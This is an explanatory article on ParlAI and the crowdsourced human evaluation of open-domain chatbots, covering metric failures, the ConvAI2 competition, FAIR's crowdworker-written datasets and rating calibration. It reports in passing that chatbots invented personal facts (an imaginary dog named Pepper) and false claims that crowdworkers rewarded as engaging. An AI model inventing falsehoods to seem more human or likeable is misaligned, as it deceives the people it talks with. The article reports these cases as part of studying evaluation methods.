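# ParlAI and the crowdsourced human evaluation of open-domain chatbots

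## How open-ended chatbots came to be judged by crowdworkers

ParlAI is an open-source software framework for chatbot research. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the laboratory of what is now Meta, released it in 2017 to give researchers one interface to conversation datasets, chatbot models and paid human judges. Most of these chatbots are open-domain, meaning they are designed to converse on any subject rather than perform a fixed task such as booking a table. The judges are crowdworkers, people paid for small tasks on an online marketplace, which in this research is usually Amazon Mechanical Turk.

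FAIR's researchers also built chatbots, most prominently the BlenderBot series, which began in 2020. They helped to organise ConvAI2, a public chatbot competition held in 2018, and devised ACUTE-Eval, a 2019 method in which a judge compares two whole conversations. According to *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a BlenderBot model first learned to predict text from a large collection of Reddit discussions, a stage called pre-training. It was then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on several smaller, purpose-built sets of conversations. Each new dataset or training method produces a new chatbot, and someone then has to judge whether it converses better than the last one.

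### Why open-ended chat has no answer key

Some conversations are easy to judge. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (Clark, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes transactional talk, in which both sides know the goal and succeed by reaching it, from social talk, which is meant to build and maintain a relationship. A table-booking program can be judged by whether it books the table, but social talk has no such check. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example of the question "What are you doing tonight?" A person might answer that they are going to the cinema or are too tired to move, or might ask what the other person has in mind. These are all good answers, even though they may share no words.

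The usual automatic scores measure how closely the words of a chatbot's reply match those of the reply a human gave at the same point in a real conversation. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the single words and runs of two, three and four words in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the human one, combines the results and marks down replies that are too short. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases. ROUGE looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both replies in the same order. These scores are reasonable for translation, where two good versions of a sentence tend to overlap, but in chat they can give a good reply a very low score. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a movie. The human reply rejects the idea and asks for something active. The chatbot's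 reply, which accepts the idea and mentions a film about Turing, is sensible but gets a BLEU score of zero.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They recruited 25 volunteers from their computer science department, rather than crowdworkers, and showed them casual exchanges from Twitter and technical help conversations from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. There were 20 conversations from each source, each with five candidate replies. One reply was random, three came from different chatbot models, and a person wrote the fifth. The volunteers rated every reply from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the others, then calculated how well each automatic score matched the human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, with 1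 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the judges against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores correlated reliably with human judgments on the Ubuntu conversations, and on Twitter the best correlation was weak. Scores based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together, did little better, although they were meant to allow for differences in wording. In one Twitter exchange, a user said they had never felt so sad, and a candidate reply was "just so happy for you". The reply scored highly on the embedding measures, probably because "happy" lies near the "welcome"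 in the human reply, but the human judges did not rate it highly. BLEU and METEOR scores also fell when a reply was much longer or shorter than the human one, while the volunteers' ratings hardly changed.

The study was small, with 100 replies per source and one human reply to compare each against. The figure of 0.95 also somewhat overstates how well the judges agreed, since it compares the averages of two groups, and individual volunteers agreed only moderately. But a later finding at ConvAI2 supported the same conclusion. The competition used a word-overlap score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which combines precision P (the share of the chatbot's words that appear in the human reply) with recall R (the share of the human's words that appear in the chatbot's). Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, found that a program could beat every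 entrant on F1 by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like". This string of common words scored 19.6, while the best entrant scored 19.5.

Perplexity works differently. It leaves the chatbot's own replies aside and measures how well the underlying model predicts what a person said next. The model gives each word of a real human reply a probability, and perplexity is

exp( −(1/m) × Σ log p(wᵢ) ),

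where m is the number of words and p(wᵢ) the probability of the i-th word given everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Liu and colleagues did not test perplexity, partly because chatbots that select stored replies instead of writing new ones have none.

There is real evidence in its favour. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, present Meena, a Google chatbot, and asked crowdworkers to mark each of its replies as sensible or not and as specific or not. Across different versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the average of those two marks. These were all versions of one system, though, and the relation is shakier elsewhere. At ConvAI2 the Hugging Face team had by far the best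 perplexity on the leaderboard, 16.28 against 29.01 for the next best, and came second when people did the judging. (The winner, Lost in Conversation, had no perplexity listed, so this is suggestive at most.)

More seriously, as Smith and colleagues explain, perplexity doesn't reflect the rule a chatbot uses to turn its probabilities into words. Changing that rule can greatly change what people think of the chatbot without changing its perplexity. Google, for example, raised Meena's score with crowdworkers from 72% to 79% by adjusting the rule and filtering the replies, without improving the underlying predictor.

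More recently, researchers have tried using large language models as judges, with mixed results. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports that the models' ratings were statistically indistinguishable from human ones. But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the strongest model judge's ratings correlated at only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings of intentionality and style. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a 2025 challenge on automatic scoring in which two teams entered the task of rating whole dialogues, and neither beat the organisers' baseline overall. How well a machine can replace a human judge seems to depend a good deal on the quality being rated. In the late 2010s, researchers who wanted reliable ratings had to ask people.

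### How a Mechanical Turk task worked

Mechanical Turk was the obvious place to find crowdworkers. Amazon launched it in late 2005, and it once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform full-time. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

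A researcher, or "requester", split a job into small pieces that a worker could complete in a web browser, such as one chat with a chatbot and a few questions about it. The requester wrote a description, set the payment and chose how many different workers should do each piece. Workers browsed the list, previewed tasks that looked worthwhile and skipped the rest, so a badly paid or badly explained task might not get done. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject a submitted answer, after which Amazon approved it automatically. Approval released the payment. Amazon added a fee of 20% to the payment, according to its *Pricing*, and a further 20% for tasks that needed ten or more workers.

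The pay was usually poor. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* calculated hourly wages from the logs of 2,676 workers, covering 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median was $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Low pay also matters for the quality of the judgements, because it gives workers good reason to hurry.

Requesters could guard against careless work in several ways. They could restrict a task to workers with certain "qualifications". Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the common ones: a minimum number of approved tasks, a minimum approval rate (95%, say), residence in a given country, or the "Masters" label that Amazon gave to workers with a long record of good results. Requesters could also give the same task to several people and compare their answers, or mix in tasks with known answers and exclude workers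 who got them wrong.

Some of these defences worked less well than requesters supposed. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers said that when a task had a minimum response time, they often did something else until the time was up. Amazon had also stopped awarding the Masters label, so requesters who insisted on it shut out everyone who had joined after 2019. Known answers are hard to find in open-ended chat, for the same reason that automatic scores fail there. Nobody can say that a conversation deserves exactly 3 out of 4. It is easier to find two conversations where one is plainly worse, which Li and colleagues count as a practical advantage of asking judges to compare.

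Crowdworkers were a compromise. Smith and colleagues note that trained experts agree with each other more and notice finer differences, but are harder to recruit, which makes a study harder to repeat. People who choose to talk to a chatbot have more natural conversations with it, but to reach them a laboratory has to release a product and keep it attractive, and other groups cannot easily rerun the experiment. Crowdworkers are paid to take part and may be very different from the eventual users, but another laboratory could repeat a test that used them by running the same code.

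### Picking a reply or rating a whole chat

Before 2019 researchers mostly put one of two kinds of question to these judges.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two chatbots based on their output. At the time, judges usually compared single replies. They read the start of a conversation between two people, then two possible next lines, one from each chatbot. Such judgements are quick and cheap, and it doesn't matter whether a judge is generous or strict, since the same person judges both chatbots. But the judge can't tell from one line how well a chatbot would do over ten. Li and colleagues point to repetition, which people are known to dislike. If a chatbot asks about your hobbies in every other message, each message still looks fine on its own. The method also doesn't test how a chatbot copes with its own earlier mistakes, because humans wrote everything before the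 line being judged.

The alternative was a Likert rating, in which the judge talked with one chatbot for several turns and then scored it on a short numbered scale, commonly 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. The rating covers the whole conversation, so it can reflect repetition and contradiction, but it takes longer to collect and costs more. Judges also use the scale differently. One may give a 3 where another would give a 4, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. Judges also tend to rate later chatbots against the first one they talk to. Li and colleagues conclude that ratings from different papers are generally not comparable, so anyone who wants to compare a new chatbot with older ones has to pay for new ratings of the older ones too.

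Differences between judges also make it harder to tell a real improvement from luck. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose that two chatbots are equally good, so that each comparison between them is a coin toss. In 100 comparisons, a split of 55 to 45 or wider will turn up more than a third of the time, which is too often to justify declaring a winner. In 1,000 comparisons, a split of 550 to 450 or wider will turn up less than once in 500 attempts. A significant difference may still be too small to matter, because with enough judgements even a trivial preference becomes significant. A real difference can also go unnoticed when judgements are few and scores are noisy, and Li and colleagues complain that this often happened with Likert ratings.

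### Enjoyment, human likeness, truthfulness and safety

Whatever the format, researchers have to decide what to ask judges, because "better" can mean several things. FAIR's tests concentrated on engagingness, which is how much a judge would like to talk with the chatbot, and humanness, which is how human it seems. A test might instead measure whether the chatbot's statements are true, or whether its replies are safe, for example free of abuse and dangerous advice. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

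A small change in the question crowdworkers are asked can reverse a ranking of chatbots. Adiwardana and colleagues built a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. When they were also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation, they judged 39% of DialoGPT's replies specific and none of the simple program's.

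A chatbot can seem more human by saying something false. In one ConvAI2 conversation, a chatbot wrote that it had a German shepherd, and when the volunteer asked for the dog's name, it said he was called Pepper. There was no dog, but a friendly stranger might give the same answer, so a judge of engagingness or humanness has good reason to reward it. Crowdworkers can also miss less obvious falsehoods. Google told crowdworkers evaluating Meena to use common sense and mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, but common sense will not catch a plausible error about an unfamiliar subject.

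To evaluate safety, researchers have to change the conversation as well as the question they ask workers, because small talk between strangers about topics like pets seldom reaches subjects on which a chatbot might say something harmful. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can instruct workers to steer towards such subjects. They add that the wording of the instructions affects what researchers find, because workers can draw out unsafe replies with open questions on sensitive topics as well as with profanity.

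## ParlAI: one framework for datasets, models and crowdworkers

Before ParlAI, conversation datasets came in many formats, and researchers often designed a model around a single dataset. *ParlAI* (Miller, Feng et al., 2017) gives the example of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph, so almost all the successful models predicted where that phrase starts and ends. A model like that can't answer a yes-or-no question unless "yes" or "no" appears in the paragraph.

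ParlAI (pronounced "par-lay") treats every task as a conversation. A factual question, a restaurant booking and a chat about films all become exchanges of messages in one format, so a model that can read and write that format can train on any of these tasks.

### How an exchange works

An "agent" in ParlAI is anything that can speak, whether a learning model, a program with hand-written replies or a person. A "teacher" is an agent that presents a task to the learner, for instance by asking the questions in a dataset one after another. A "world" is the environment in which agents talk. The simplest has two agents that take turns, but a world can also hold a larger group.

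Every message is a set of named fields. The fields are all optional, though nearly every message has text, and researchers can add new fields.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Text | What the speaker says |
| ID | Who is speaking |
| Reward | A number that tells the receiver how well it is doing |
| Episode done | Whether the conversation is over |
| Labels | The answers that the teacher is hoping for |
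| Label candidates | Options to choose from, as in a multiple-choice test |
| Text candidates | The learner's guesses, in order of preference |
| Metrics | The teacher's report on the learner's performance |
| Image | A picture to talk about |

The world runs in steps. In each step, each agent acts in turn by producing a message, which the world passes to all the others to observe. With one teacher and one student, the teacher acts, the student observes, the student acts and the teacher observes.

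Miller and colleagues illustrate this with bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories that test simple reasoning. The teacher's first message says that Sam went to the kitchen and Pat gave Sam the milk, then asks where the milk is. The labels field contains "kitchen", and the candidates are "hallway", "kitchen" and "bathroom". The student replies "hallway", which the teacher can mark wrong by comparing it with the label.

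In the next step, the teacher says that Sam went to the hallway and Pat went to the bathroom, and asks the same question. This message doesn't mention who has the milk, so the student has to remember the first message. The student says "hallway" again, which is now correct. The teacher's second message also marks the end of the conversation. In a test, the messages would be the same but without the labels.

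A crowdworker fits into this loop the same way a model does. When another agent sends a message, ParlAI shows it on a chat page in the worker's browser and sends the worker's reply back to the other agents in the standard format. ParlAI's documentation, by Urbanek, Dinan and colleagues, describes workers as "just another type of agent". Because the format is the same for people and programs, a researcher can swap one for the other without changing the other agents' code.

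This let chatbot researchers use a single set-up for several purposes. Two workers could talk to each other to produce training data, or a model could replace one of them and the remaining worker could rate the chat. Researchers could also test a task first in a "sandbox" that involved no payments. The first release included two examples, one for collecting questions and answers about a paragraph and one for having workers rate a bot.

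### The first release

When ParlAI came out in 2017, it supported over 20 tasks in five groups: question answering, filling in a missing word, conversations with a goal, chit-chat, and conversations about images. Open-ended chat was only a small part of it at first. Researchers chose a task by typing its name in a command, and could enter several names to train on several tasks at once. Meta AI later put the number of public datasets at more than 40 on an undated page.

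To demonstrate the framework, Miller and colleagues trained DrQA, a model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a text, on SQuAD and ten of the bAbI tasks. They trained a separate model for each task and also a single model on all of them. On SQuAD, the separate model gave exactly the right answer to 66.4% of questions and the combined model to 63.4%. Both versions were nearly perfect on seven of the bAbI tasks. With combined training, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 54.3% on questions that required two facts from the story, and rose from 45.4% to 58.1% on those that required three.

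Miller and colleagues conclude that training on many tasks at once did not help, and they present this as a challenge for other researchers. The common format also left out information that had helped DrQA, which had previously scored 69.5% on SQuAD with training data that marked where in the paragraph each answer was. ParlAI's messages deliberately have no field for this, to discourage models that fit only one dataset. The experiment showed that ParlAI made such comparisons easy to run, but not that training on more kinds of conversation would make a model converse better. Datasets that FAIR collected later provided better evidence for that.

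### Four datasets written by crowdworkers

Between 2018 and 2020, FAIR's researchers paid crowdworkers to write four sets of English conversations and shared them through ParlAI. FAIR later trained the BlenderBot chatbots on all four.

The first was PersonaChat, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) created in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* to fix chatbots that had no consistent personality and gave vague answers. They asked workers to invent 1,155 characters, or "personas", each described in at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona to play and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. This produced 10,907 conversations with 162,064 messages.

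In an early trial, workers talked about themselves too much, so the researchers added an instruction to "both ask questions and answer questions of your chat partner". They also capped messages at 15 words, blocked workers from copying sentences from the persona and paid a bonus for good conversations.

In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), Rashkin, Smith and colleagues used ParlAI to hire 810 workers in the United States, who produced the 24,850 conversations in Empathetic Dialogues. Each worker picked an emotion from a short list, such as "proud" or "afraid", and described a time when they had felt that way. They then told the story to another worker, who could see neither the emotion nor the description and had to infer the feeling from the chat. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020) notes that the listeners were told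 to show empathy.

There were 32 emotions, and the researchers steered workers towards the ones that others had chosen least. The conversations averaged just over four messages. The median worker took part in 8 conversations, but the mean was 61 because a minority of very active workers wrote a large share of them.

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) gave the two workers unequal roles. The "apprentice" was a curious learner who was supposed to explore a topic in depth while keeping the conversation fun. The "wizard" was the expert, who saw Wikipedia paragraphs that might be relevant before each reply and clicked on the sentence they wanted to use, if any. Wizards were instructed to work the text into a relevant and, if possible, engaging reply rather than parrot it. The workers produced 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including commuting and Gouda cheese.

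The fourth dataset, Blended Skill Talk, combined the other three. In *Can You Put it All Together*, Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) told workers to be knowledgeable, be empathetic or give details about their persona when appropriate. The 2,679 workers produced 6,808 conversations, 4,819 of them for training.

In each conversation, one of the two workers also saw three suggested replies. These came from three chatbots, each of which had trained on one of the earlier datasets. The worker could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and used one in about a fifth of their messages. The researchers threw out conversations in which, among other things, someone wrote very short messages, repeated themselves too much or wrote something that a safety classifier flagged. (A safety classifier is a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, mainly to catch offensive language.)

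With this dataset, combined training did seem to help. Workers chatted with different models and rated each one from 1 to 5 on how much they would like to have a long conversation with it. Models trained on only one of the three earlier datasets scored between 2.6 and 3.0. A model trained on all three and then on Blended Skill Talk scored 3.6, with a margin of error of 0.2 or 0.3.

### The same workers as writers and judges

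In all four projects, crowdworkers wrote the conversations and other crowdworkers, or perhaps sometimes the same ones, rated the resulting chatbots. They rated qualities close to the ones the writers had been trying to show.

| Dataset | What the writers had to do | What the judges rated from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | Play a character and get to know a stranger | Fluency, engagingness, consistency |
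| Empathetic Dialogues | Talk about an emotional experience, or respond with empathy | Empathy, relevance, fluency |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Discuss a topic in depth and keep it fun | How much they liked the conversation |
| Blended Skill Talk | Show knowledge, empathy or personality as appropriate | Knowledge, empathy, how much the chatbot talked about itself, wish for a long conversation |

The instructions to the writers therefore largely determined what counted as a good conversation. It was a friendly, balanced exchange of short messages between strangers.

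The overlap was greatest for PersonaChat. Zhang and colleagues tested their models in almost exactly the set-up they had used to collect the data. Workers got a persona and the same instructions as in data collection, and did not know their partner was a chatbot. Models trained on PersonaChat scored between 3.13 and 3.88 for engagingness, compared with 1.75 for a model trained on Twitter and about 2.1 to 2.2 for models trained on film and television subtitles. Human partners scored 4.25.

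PersonaChat is probably better training material for a friendly chatbot than film dialogue. But the models trained on it, unlike the others, had also seen thousands of examples of the exact situation in the test. Zhang and colleagues say the dataset is particularly strong on the beginnings of conversations between strangers. The ratings are weak evidence of how a chatbot would do in a tenth conversation with the same person, or with someone who wanted to argue.

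Zhang and colleagues found that giving a model the other speaker's persona did little to help it predict the next message, apparently because most workers talked about their own interests. They suggest that instructing workers to talk about their partner's interests would probably change the result.

Empathetic Dialogues offers some evidence that its training data helped models beyond its own test. A model trained only on Reddit scored 2.31 out of 5 for empathy, and fine-tuning raised this to 3.25. Replies written by people scored 4.19. Rashkin and colleagues then tried a similar model on DailyDialog, a separate dataset from websites for learners of English. Fine-tuning on Empathetic Dialogues raised its success at finding the right reply among 100 from 39% to 45%. On Reddit conversations the figure fell from 59% to 56%. So some of what the model learned carried over to other polite conversation,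 though this test was automatic and no one rated the replies.

None of the questions put to judges in the table was about whether the chatbot's statements were true or safe. In one of the Wizard of Wikipedia tests, a model told a worker that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers, and the worker answered "Well I knew they were good for something." The worker was rating how much they liked the chat, so they had no reason to check the claim.

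Dinan, Roller and colleagues measured knowledge automatically, by how many words a speaker's messages shared with the Wikipedia page on the topic. On topics from the training data, human partners scored 11.1 and the highest-scoring model 30.0, so the measure mostly reflects borrowing from Wikipedia. Asking workers directly about knowledge was not very informative either. When Smith, Williamson and colleagues asked how knowledgeable each chatbot was, the one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia scored 3.3 and the one trained on Empathetic Dialogues 3.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

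### What a shared framework gained and risked

Miller and colleagues hoped ParlAI would let research groups compare their experiments on Mechanical Turk, which had been difficult before. In some ways it did, because a group could publish the code for a human evaluation with its model, and others could run the same test with the same wording. The documentation lists ready-made tasks for chatting with a model, marking individual replies and running ACUTE-Eval. The *Projects* page also names HotPotQA and CoQA, two question-answering datasets whose makers used ParlAI's Mechanical Turk tools.

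Researchers could also reuse saved conversations. Li and colleagues took 100 chats per model from the Wizard of Wikipedia tests and, without collecting new ones, had new judges compare them, this time on knowledge as well as engagingness. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, could compare BlenderBot with Google's unreleased Meena because Google had published some of Meena's conversations. They complain that Google did not publish the exact wording of its questions to judges, which made other comparisons difficult.

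ParlAI also gave researchers shared safety tools, including a list of unsafe words and a classifier that FAIR had trained partly on messages written to fool earlier versions. Roller and colleagues warn that such classifiers still make mistakes. They also say that the four datasets were generally safer than Reddit because the workers who wrote them had explicit instructions not to use toxic language.

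When Smith, Williamson and colleagues asked workers to rate chatbots, they took the further precaution of discarding all the work of anyone whose messages the classifier flagged as unsafe. This was a sensible way to exclude careless or abusive workers, but it also removed the conversations in which a chatbot had to respond to an offensive person, which are the most likely to reveal a safety problem.

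A bigger risk was that one laboratory's choices would shape everyone's idea of progress. Each of FAIR's datasets drew on the previous ones. Wizard of Wikipedia took its topics from PersonaChat's personas, which other workers had matched to Wikipedia pages. Blended Skill Talk took its personas from an expanded version of PersonaChat made for the ConvAI2 competition, and its opening lines from all three earlier datasets. The suggested replies also influenced the conversations. The worker who didn't see them continued in the style of the other worker's last message 46% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

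The datasets soon became standard tests. *Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems* (2019) evaluates its model only on PersonaChat and Wizard of Wikipedia. *BotsTalk* (2022) adapts ConvAI2 and Wizard of Wikipedia to generate a large new dataset by machine. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) still uses Empathetic Dialogues as a benchmark, six years after its release. The people who wrote Empathetic Dialogues and the 221 who rated the first models trained on it were all American crowdworkers, so a high score on it partly reflects their idea of a sympathetic reply.

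ParlAI's creators wanted to stop researchers from tailoring their models to a single dataset. The same problem can arise with a family of datasets that have similar instructions, especially when one laboratory writes the datasets, designs the questions for judges and tests its own chatbots. FAIR partly addressed this by letting anyone inspect the instructions and add a different task. Roller and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings depend heavily on the set-up, including the instructions and the length of the conversation. They released their models so that others could examine them in other ways.

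### Mephisto and the end of ParlAI

The Mechanical Turk part of ParlAI grew into a separate tool called Mephisto, which Meta AI announced in March 2022 in *Introducing Mephisto*. Urbanek and Ringshia (2023), in *Mephisto*, explain that ParlAI required every crowdsourcing task to be structured as a conversation, which did not suit tasks such as labelling images. They also wanted more researchers to publish the code they used to collect data. In November 2022, they checked 35 of the most cited machine learning datasets and found that 31 had some description of the crowdsourcing process, but only 3 had the code for it.

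Mephisto splits a job into parts that a researcher can replace separately. One part defines the task and what the worker sees, another runs the server, a third connects to a marketplace and a fourth stores the results. It also has ready-made quality checks, such as a training stage for new workers and occasional questions with known answers. ParlAI rewrote its conversation tasks to run on Mephisto, and its documentation includes instructions for finding the older code.

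Mephisto left pay and fairness to the researcher. Meta AI said in 2022 that it planned to add warnings about fair pay. Urbanek and Ringshia wrote in 2023 that users could override the recommended settings and that underpayment and biased datasets could still occur.

Meta stopped maintaining ParlAI in 2023 and, according to the notice on its GitHub page, archived it on November 3, making the code read-only. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates the repository to April 2017 and counted 2,090 copies by other users ("forks") in September 2024. Mephisto's last update was in December 2024, and Ecosyste.ms lists it as archived too.

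In 2026, people can still download and install ParlAI and read its worker instructions and evaluation code. Repeating one of FAIR's human evaluations is harder because ParlAI's crowdsourcing tasks recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. A researcher would have to connect the code to another marketplace, then find out whether its workers judge chatbots the same way Mechanical Turk's did.

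## Rating scales: the ConvAI2 competition and a study of 28 chatbot settings

ConvAI2 ran from April to December 2018 and ended at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The organisers, Dinan and colleagues, wanted a standard test of open-domain chatbots that combined automatic scores with human ratings. The 23 teams built chatbots for the PersonaChat task, in which two strangers play characters and get to know each other. The teams could train them on the PersonaChat conversations and any other public data. The organisers collected 1,015 new conversations for the test and kept them secret.

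### Automatic scores, then crowdworkers

The automatic round scored chatbots on perplexity, F1 and hits@1. Hits@1 is how often a chatbot picks the real next message from a list of 20, in which the other 19 are random, so guessing would give 5%. A team's place depended on its best rank on any of the three scores, so chatbots that selected stored replies could compete with those that wrote their own. The Hugging Face team came first on all three.

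The top seven teams qualified for the human round, and one dropped out. Crowdworkers had 100 chats with each remaining chatbot. The worker and the chatbot each got a persona and talked for four to six turns. The worker then answered the question "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Chatbot | Perplexity (lower is better) | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
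| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1% | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.3 | 80.7% | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8% | – | 2.44 |
| Organisers' baseline | – | 55.2% | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.9 | 13.8% | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Human partner | – | – | – | 3.48 |

Lost in Conversation won, and its score was closer to the humans' score than to Hugging Face's. But it picked the right message only 17% of the time, compared with 81% for Hugging Face. The crowdworkers rated ADAPT Centre lowest, although it had the second-best F1.

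Workers also guessed which of two personas their partner had been playing. They were right 93% of the time for ADAPT Centre, the chatbot rated least enjoyable, and 90% of the time for the winner. Dinan and colleagues often saw chatbots repeat lines from their persona almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to recognise but the conversation dull.

### Why Hugging Face lost

The organisers could not at first explain the result. Both leading chatbots generated their own replies using Transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. *Meetup Deep Learning Paris 2019 01 30* (2019), a set of slides on the two systems, describes their pre-training as the same and their later adaptation as different. However, Dinan and colleagues list different training texts for them.

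Dinan and colleagues looked in the chat logs for an explanation of the ranking, but neither rare words nor repetition clearly accounted for it. The winner repeated itself more than Hugging Face's chatbot did, with 86% of its replies unique across all its chats, compared with 97% for Hugging Face. The chats were probably too short for workers to notice the repetition.

The organisers then re-rated a random sample of the chats without knowing which chatbot was which. In this sample, crowdworkers had given Lost in Conversation an average of 3.29 and Hugging Face 2.80. One of the new raters gave them averages of 2.78 and 2.47, and the other gave 2.71 and 2.00. Both were stricter than the crowdworkers but also rated Lost in Conversation higher, so the result probably didn't depend on who did the rating.

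A common complaint in their written comments was that the Hugging Face chatbot "asked too many questions". The organisers counted how often each speaker began a message with a word like "what" or "how". In 100 chats, Hugging Face's chatbot did so 107 times and human partners 12 times. None of the automatic scores could reflect this, because they measured one message at a time.

Dinan and colleagues call this conclusion tentative. The two chatbots differed in other ways, and nobody tested the Hugging Face chatbot with fewer questions. Even the best chatbots also contradicted themselves within a few turns. One said it was a professional runner and then that it was not very athletic. Another asked what the human did for a living after the human had mentioned working on computers, and the human replied, "I just told you silly".

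### The discarded volunteer ratings

The organisers had also planned to use ratings from unpaid volunteers. From July 2018, people could chat with the competing bots on Facebook Messenger or Telegram and rate them out of 5. This was closer to how people would use a real chatbot, but many of the chats were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions. In one, the volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5, which was higher than the 4 given by the volunteer who heard about Pepper, the imaginary German shepherd.

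Dinan and colleagues had no systematic way to separate the good chats from the bad ones, so they ignored all the volunteer ratings and let the crowdworkers decide the winner. That was reasonable for a competition with a prize, but it meant that the chatbots' responses to abuse did not count towards the results, as in the later Blended Skill Talk tests.

Volunteers tended to give lower scores than crowdworkers did. Ratings from paid workers may therefore overstate how much ordinary users would enjoy a chatbot, but the comparison is weak because so many chats were spoiled.

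### Correcting for generous and harsh judges

The final ConvAI2 scores were not plain averages, because the organisers adjusted them for generous and harsh judges. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, had proposed the method, called Bayesian calibration. It treats every rating as a sum:

rating = quality of the chatbot + bias of the judge + random noise.

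Researchers see only the ratings, so a program estimates which chatbot qualities and judge biases would best explain all of them together. It starts by assuming that a chatbot is as likely to be good as bad, and that a judge's bias is usually less than one point up or down.

Suppose that two judges, Ana and Ben, each have four chats with two chatbots, X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 3, 3, 3 | 4 |
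| Ben's ratings | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Plain average | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After calibration | about 2.2 | about 2.8 |

The plain averages are equal, although both judges rated Y one point higher than X. X benefited from having most of its chats with Ana, who gives higher ratings than Ben. Calibration treats much of the difference between Ana's and Ben's ratings as bias, which puts Y ahead. Y's lead is less than a full point because, with only eight ratings, some of the pattern could be noise.

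Calibration can change which method appears better. Kulikov and colleagues compared different ways of choosing the words of a reply, using the same trained model and about 50 chats for each. Two of the methods had plain averages of 2.80 and 2.67. After calibration they scored 2.67 and 2.70, so the first method no longer led. At ConvAI2, calibration did not change the order of the teams.

The calibration formula gives each judge a single fixed bias, so it can't correct for someone who never uses the ends of the scale, or who is harsh only towards chatbots that ask a lot of questions. It also can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge overrates cheerful chatbots, those chatbots' calibrated scores will still be too high. Calibration also works poorly when each judge meets only one chatbot, because a high rating could then equally be due to a generous judge or a good chatbot.

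### Four properties the researchers could adjust

ConvAI2 suggested that the number of questions a chatbot asked mattered, but testing this required chatbots that differed in little else. See et al. (2019) built such chatbots for *What makes a good conversation? How controllable attributes affect human judgments*. They pre-trained a fairly small neural network on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then fine-tuned it on PersonaChat. They then adjusted four properties of its messages to produce 28 versions to test.

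They used two methods. An ordinary chatbot learns P(y | x), the probability of a reply y given the conversation so far, x. In **conditional training**, it learns P(y | x, z), where z is a setting that the researchers can choose later. To control question-asking, See and colleagues sorted the training examples into 11 groups, numbered 0 to 10. Question marks appeared in none of the replies in group 0, 70% of those in group 7 and all of those in group 10. They gave the model the group number with each example, and it learned how the number related to question-asking. The researchers could then choose one number for a whole chat without specifying which replies should contain questions.

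**Weighted decoding** leaves the training alone and changes how the chatbot picks its words. As it writes a reply, the chatbot gives each possible next word w a score:

score(w) = score of the reply so far + log P(w | everything so far) + Σ weightᵢ × featureᵢ(w).

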